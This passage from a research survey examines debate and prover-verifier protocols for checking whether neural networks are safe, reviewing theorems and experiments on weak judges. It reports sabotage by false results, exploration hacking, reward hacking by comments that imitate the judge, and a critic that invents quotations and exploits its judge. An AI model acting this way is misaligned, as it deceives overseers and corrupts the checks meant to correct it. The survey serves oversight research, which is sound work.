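The opponent calculates some weights and draws a random number, without having to read the papers or know which are flawed. For a simple rule such as majority vote, a short program could do this. The protocol therefore removes most of the need for a strong second model. In this respect it resembles the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues for robust computations. Li and colleagues show that robustness in that sense is a special case of low sensitivity for a single step of the argument.

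They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. If an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each of its $d$ levels and ends in questions that are all different, the judge and an honest opponent together need on the order of $\rho^d$ questions to tell a true conclusion from a false one. This bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which reduces the judge's questions to a handful but requires the opponent to predict the answers to all the others.

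### The sensitivity of "all cases are safe"

A single unsafe case would overturn the conclusion that all $N$ cases are safe. Each case is therefore a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is $N$. Random sampling does not reduce the work, because if one case in a million is unsafe, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Grouping the cases doesn't reduce the overall sensitivity. The proponent could divide a million cases into 100 groups, each group into 100 smaller groups, and each of those into 100 cases. The sensitivity at each level would be 100, but multiplied over three levels it would still be a million. By contrast, the claim that some case is unsafe has a sensitivity of 1 if the proponent names an unsafe case, because the whole claim then depends on that case.

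The proponent can lower the sensitivity by claiming less. Suppose it says that all million cases are safe but only needs to convince the judge that at least 99% are. If that weaker claim were false, more than 10,000 of its answers would be false, so the sensitivity is only about 100. But the weaker claim allows up to 10,000 violations, and testing random prompts supports the same kind of claim.

A debate can also divide the claim by reasons instead of cases. The earlier CROWN example proved in a few lines that an output stays at or below 3 for infinitely many inputs. A debate about that proof has a sensitivity equal to the number of lines, because one wrong line invalidates the proof. For the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou's certificates had about 13,000 leaves per claim, which is a lot to sample, but an opponent can easily check them all. However, some safe networks may have no short list of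 reasons.

Arithmetisation lowers the sensitivity much more, because a single violation can then be detected at almost every field point. But it requires a formula for the specification, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in this way.

The opponent can still help by searching better. The bound of $N$ questions applies only if it has to ask about one case at a time. An opponent with the network's weights can follow the effect of small changes in the input, or use a verification program to rule out whole regions at once. If it finds a violation, it can refute the safety claim in one move by showing that violation to the judge, whatever the sensitivity. If it finds none, how much the judge learns depends on how good the search was.

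### Can debaters learn to play well?

The theorems about debate describe what the best strategies achieve, but in practice training has to produce those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know the judge's rule. They have to infer it from verdicts that show who won but not the correct answers.

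There are problems that opposed debaters cannot learn at all but that the same debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. This counts against the idea that an adversarial contest is always the best way to train. Checking the finished model's claims still requires an opponent, because cooperating debaters could also cooperate in a deception.

Each wrong verdict from the judge can lead the learner to make several mistakes. For every constant $d>1$, Lechner and colleagues find a problem that can be learned with at most $d$ mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes on that problem. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the best methods eventually make errors only about as often as the labels are wrong.

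### What a safety case based on debate assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, typically for 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre.

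The argument has four parts. Training has made the agent good at debate. Such an agent gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. This fraction stays small during use because training continues. The few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The sketch depends on several assumptions that nobody can yet fully support:

- **No held-back arguments.** The debaters must not avoid strong arguments during training in order to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call this failure exploration hacking and say that there is no robust way to rule it out yet.
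- **No winning obfuscation.** The debate protocol must prevent arguments with flaws that neither side can locate. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this.
- **Stability.** Small errors in the sub-claims must not change the conclusion. Without stability the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but useless if it happens often.
- **Good human judgement.** The people at the end of each debate, or the models that imitate them, must not make systematic mistakes.
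- **Low stakes.** No small number of bad actions may cause unacceptable harm before the next round of training.

Exploration hacking would give another reason to doubt that an opponent's silence means there is no violation. A weak opponent fails to find a violation, while one that holds back may have found a violation and not reported it. One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep training the opponent against a fixed proponent. If the proponent's score hardly falls, its earlier wins probably didn't depend on the opponent holding back.

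The sketch allows for some harmful errors by the agent. It bounds their share of the agent's actions by some $\varepsilon$ and assumes that a hostile and capable system chose each one. If the agent takes a million actions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the developers have to show that 1,000 such errors could do no serious damage. The isolated data centre and the regular resets are meant to make this plausible.

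Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from the sketch today. Even if all its assumptions held, it would not cover settings in which a few errors could be catastrophic. In those settings, developers would need to show that the agent makes no such error on any input, because continued training would come too late to prevent the first one.

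## What happens when trained models play prover and verifier?

Theorems about interactive proofs describe a prover that makes no mistakes and a verifier that follows a fixed program. A language model learns either role from examples and sometimes makes mistakes. The prover's mistakes leave some true claims unproved, and the verifier's may lead it to accept false ones.

### A trained prover and a fixed verifier

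In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. Their self-proving model answers a question and then proves the answer to a verifier that people have written and analysed. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, so it doesn't depend on how the model learned or on its goals.

Completeness is different, because training cannot guarantee that a model will match the honest prover. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model's success as an average, which they call its verifiability. For a model $P$, a verifier $V$ and inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, it is

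$$\mathrm{ver}(P)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}\bigl[V \text{ accepts the answer } y \text{ after questioning } P\bigr].$$

If $V$ accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, a model with verifiability $\beta$ answers correctly with probability at least $\beta-s$. Unlike a high average benchmark score, $V$ also protects the user of a single answer, because it would probably have rejected that answer if it were wrong.

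In the experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters computes the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of coefficients $-1$ and 3:

$$(-1)\cdot 84+3\cdot 30=6.$$

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger. Every wrong answer fails at least one of these checks. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30. The number 3 divides both, but it fails because every combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, so no coefficients give 3.

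Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to imitate conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, which needs no such examples, the model plays the prover, and training reinforces its messages whenever the verifier accepts. The model learns only from accepted attempts, so it must already succeed sometimes. Transcript learning can get it to that point. In a variant of transcript learning, the examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the coefficients.

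| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model answers correctly almost every time but fails to prove about 40% of its answers. Most of the unproved answers are right, but the verifier cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. Verifier feedback helped slowly, over four million training steps, while 100,000 were enough for the version with intermediate steps.

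The claim about the divisor is universal because it means that no larger number divides both inputs. But it has a short certificate, and the verifier sends no challenges. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write certificates, but not whether it can learn to answer random challenges.

The definition also covers sumcheck and every other interactive proof, but these would be much harder for a model to learn. A model that gets each of 1,000 sumcheck messages exactly right with probability 99.9% completes only 37% of its proofs. Training examples are also hard to produce, because nobody can run the honest prover on large formulas. Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards, by choosing a proof and then constructing a question that it answers. They warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the construction instead of the task. Their convergence theorem,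 which relies on simplifying assumptions, also requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends. Two coefficients take a handful of tokens, while the sumcheck messages for the earlier formula with 1,000 variables fill 170 kilobytes.

### When the verifier learns too

A fixed verifier needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which many tasks lack. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, therefore train the verifier as well, using examples with known answers. They compare several protocols:

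| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | one | one message from the prover | NP |
| mac | two, opposed | one message from the provers | MA |
| debate | two, opposed | many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | one | many rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | two, unable to communicate | many rounds | NEXP |

The last column describes the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Hammond and Adam-Day treat nip as a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds. They prove that the two strategies form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are an approximate equilibrium of this game. The verifier's loss in this game is its error on the worst possible input, but training normally reduces the average error. A verifier that always misjudges one program in a million has a very low average error but the highest possible error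 on that program. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error is enough, but these conditions don't always hold.

Their first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes each are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. With nip, the verifier learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. A simple strategy for this task is to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. An adp verifier cannot use this strategy because it cannot ask questions, and Hammond and Adam-Day think that a second prover makes the strategy harder to learn.

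The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a description in ordinary language. For each problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds. The nip and mnip protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. But the training method had made the lone verifier too reluctant to accept programs. A modified method made that verifier much more accurate, so part of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline.

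Hammond and Adam-Day also had the verifier judge each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols did clearly better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best. The measure is closer to a worst-case test than average accuracy is, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers from training.

A trained verifier loses the guarantee that it is sound against every prover. A new prover may find messages that fool it, and no theorem limits how often. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness for such a verifier as rejecting every incorrect solution to every problem. That is itself a universal claim about a neural network, so establishing it involves the same difficulty the verifier was meant to remove. Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should take their methods, in their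 current form, as a guarantee of safety.

Using a language model as the verifier without further training doesn't restore the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) measures whether accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones, and doesn't claim formal soundness. The difference shrank sharply on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the verdicts were close to chance. An incorrect answer may not need an elaborate trick to get past such a verifier. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used language models to grade school mathematics and trained other models to get high grades from them. The incorrect answers that the graders accepted were ordinary wrong solutions.

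### Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

A second model that argues against the prover might make up for the weakness of a learned verifier. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that a judge became more accurate as the debaters trained, but did not when a single model trained to persuade it. Other studies from that period found that debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see.

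A judge of a network's safety would see the whole claim, so recent experiments that hide no text from the judge are more relevant. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids.

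The score is macro-F1, which counts performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Own check, consultancy | Own check, debate |
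|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges often just summarised what it said. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

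The critic's first message produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds added nothing measurable. On programming problems, this message could name an input on which the program fails, which is the opponent's only move in the one-move debate described earlier. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. The critics' mistakes were mostly missed faults, so a judge that relies on such a critic will tend to accept the programs whose faults are hardest to find.

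### Training against a weak judge

Training is a harder test of a judge, because the stronger model can learn which mistakes the judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution. The solution writer's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

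Without a critic, the author's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, since without the true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

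The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited each critique to 50–150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. It invented quotations from the solution when facing a deliberately weakened judge.

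Most of these tricks would fail in a debate about whether a network has a violation. The critic can be required to name an input, and an ordinary program can then expose a false accusation by running the network on that input once. This check does not help if the critic fails to report a violation.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had less success with prover-estimator debate, which was designed for flaws that nobody can locate. They trained language models to play both roles on questions about long texts. The models exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning the truthful strategies that the theory predicts. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, not just model size. But their base model had only a billion parameters, so it is unclear how stronger models would do.

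### People and models as judges

Results for model judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The experiments included 507 people in total, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

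Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one side. Guessing would give 50%, so debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but individual judges were still unreliable. A weighted vote among several people was more accurate, at 65.3%.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain that decline. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less to correct. These accuracies are averages over a set of questions, so even a judge that is right 90% of the time gives no useful bound on the chance that one particular network has a hidden violation.

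### Has any experiment tested a claim that no violation exists?

None of these experiments asked a trained prover to establish that a neural network has no violation, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The programming tasks come closest, because the claim that a program meets its description is also universal and covers every input the program may receive.

However, the researchers decided which programs were correct by running a finite set of tests. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried. If a critic finds such an input, its valid objection counts as a mistake. This is a practical concern, since Elasky and colleagues found from debate transcripts that the tests in another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, did not always match the problem descriptions. Programming tasks with such labels can show that debate helps a judge find ordinary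 bugs, but not how often a judge accepts a program whose only fault escapes the tests.

### A test with a known answer

A suitable test would use networks small enough to check completely. A network that reads 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can quickly run it on all of them. Researchers would then know exactly how many violations, if any, each network has.

They could also plant a violation. For an input $a$ that contains $k$ ones, the unit

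$$t_a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}x_i-\sum_{i:\,a_i=0}x_i-k+1\Bigr)$$

gives 1 on $a$ and 0 on every other input. For $a=(1,0)$ it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the unit $h_2$ from the earlier example. Suppose the specification sets an upper limit on the output of a safe network. Adding $t_a$ to this output with a large enough weight creates exactly one violation. If the constant in the unit is $-k$ instead of $-k+1$, the unit never becomes active and the network stays safe. The safe and unsafe networks then differ in a single number.

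Models might learn to recognise the planted unit. Amit and colleagues raise a similar concern about questions constructed backwards. The test should therefore include ordinarily trained networks in which the complete search found violations. It should also limit the verifier to perhaps 1,000 runs of each network, since otherwise the verifier could try every input. With this limit, if only one input violates the claim, random testing finds it about 0.1% of the time.

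The researchers could then compare three arrangements on the same networks:

- **A trained judge hears arguments from one or two models.** The main result is the share of unsafe networks that it accepts. After its training ends, new provers should train specifically to fool it, because success against familiar provers says little about soundness.
- **An opponent names an input and a program runs the network on it.** No safe network can fail this test, so the result to measure is how often the opponent finds the violation in an unsafe one.
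- **A trained prover faces a fixed verifier that uses the GKR protocol.** The proof would cover a run on all the inputs, as described earlier. Theory already limits false acceptances, and the experiment would measure how many safe networks the model can prove safe. A conventional program could supply honest transcripts for training, because a million inputs are few enough to process.

Even a perfect score for the trained judge would support only a statistical conclusion, like the earlier one from random prompts, and only for similar networks and the same provers. The fixed verifier's error bound, by contrast, would hold for every network and every prover.

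The size of the networks should also vary. Models could train on networks with 10 to 16 input bits and be tested on networks with up to 24, which have about 17 million inputs and are still easy to check completely. An opponent that only guesses inputs would find a single violation half as often with each additional bit. If a trained opponent's success rate fell much more slowly, it would have learned to find violations from the weights.
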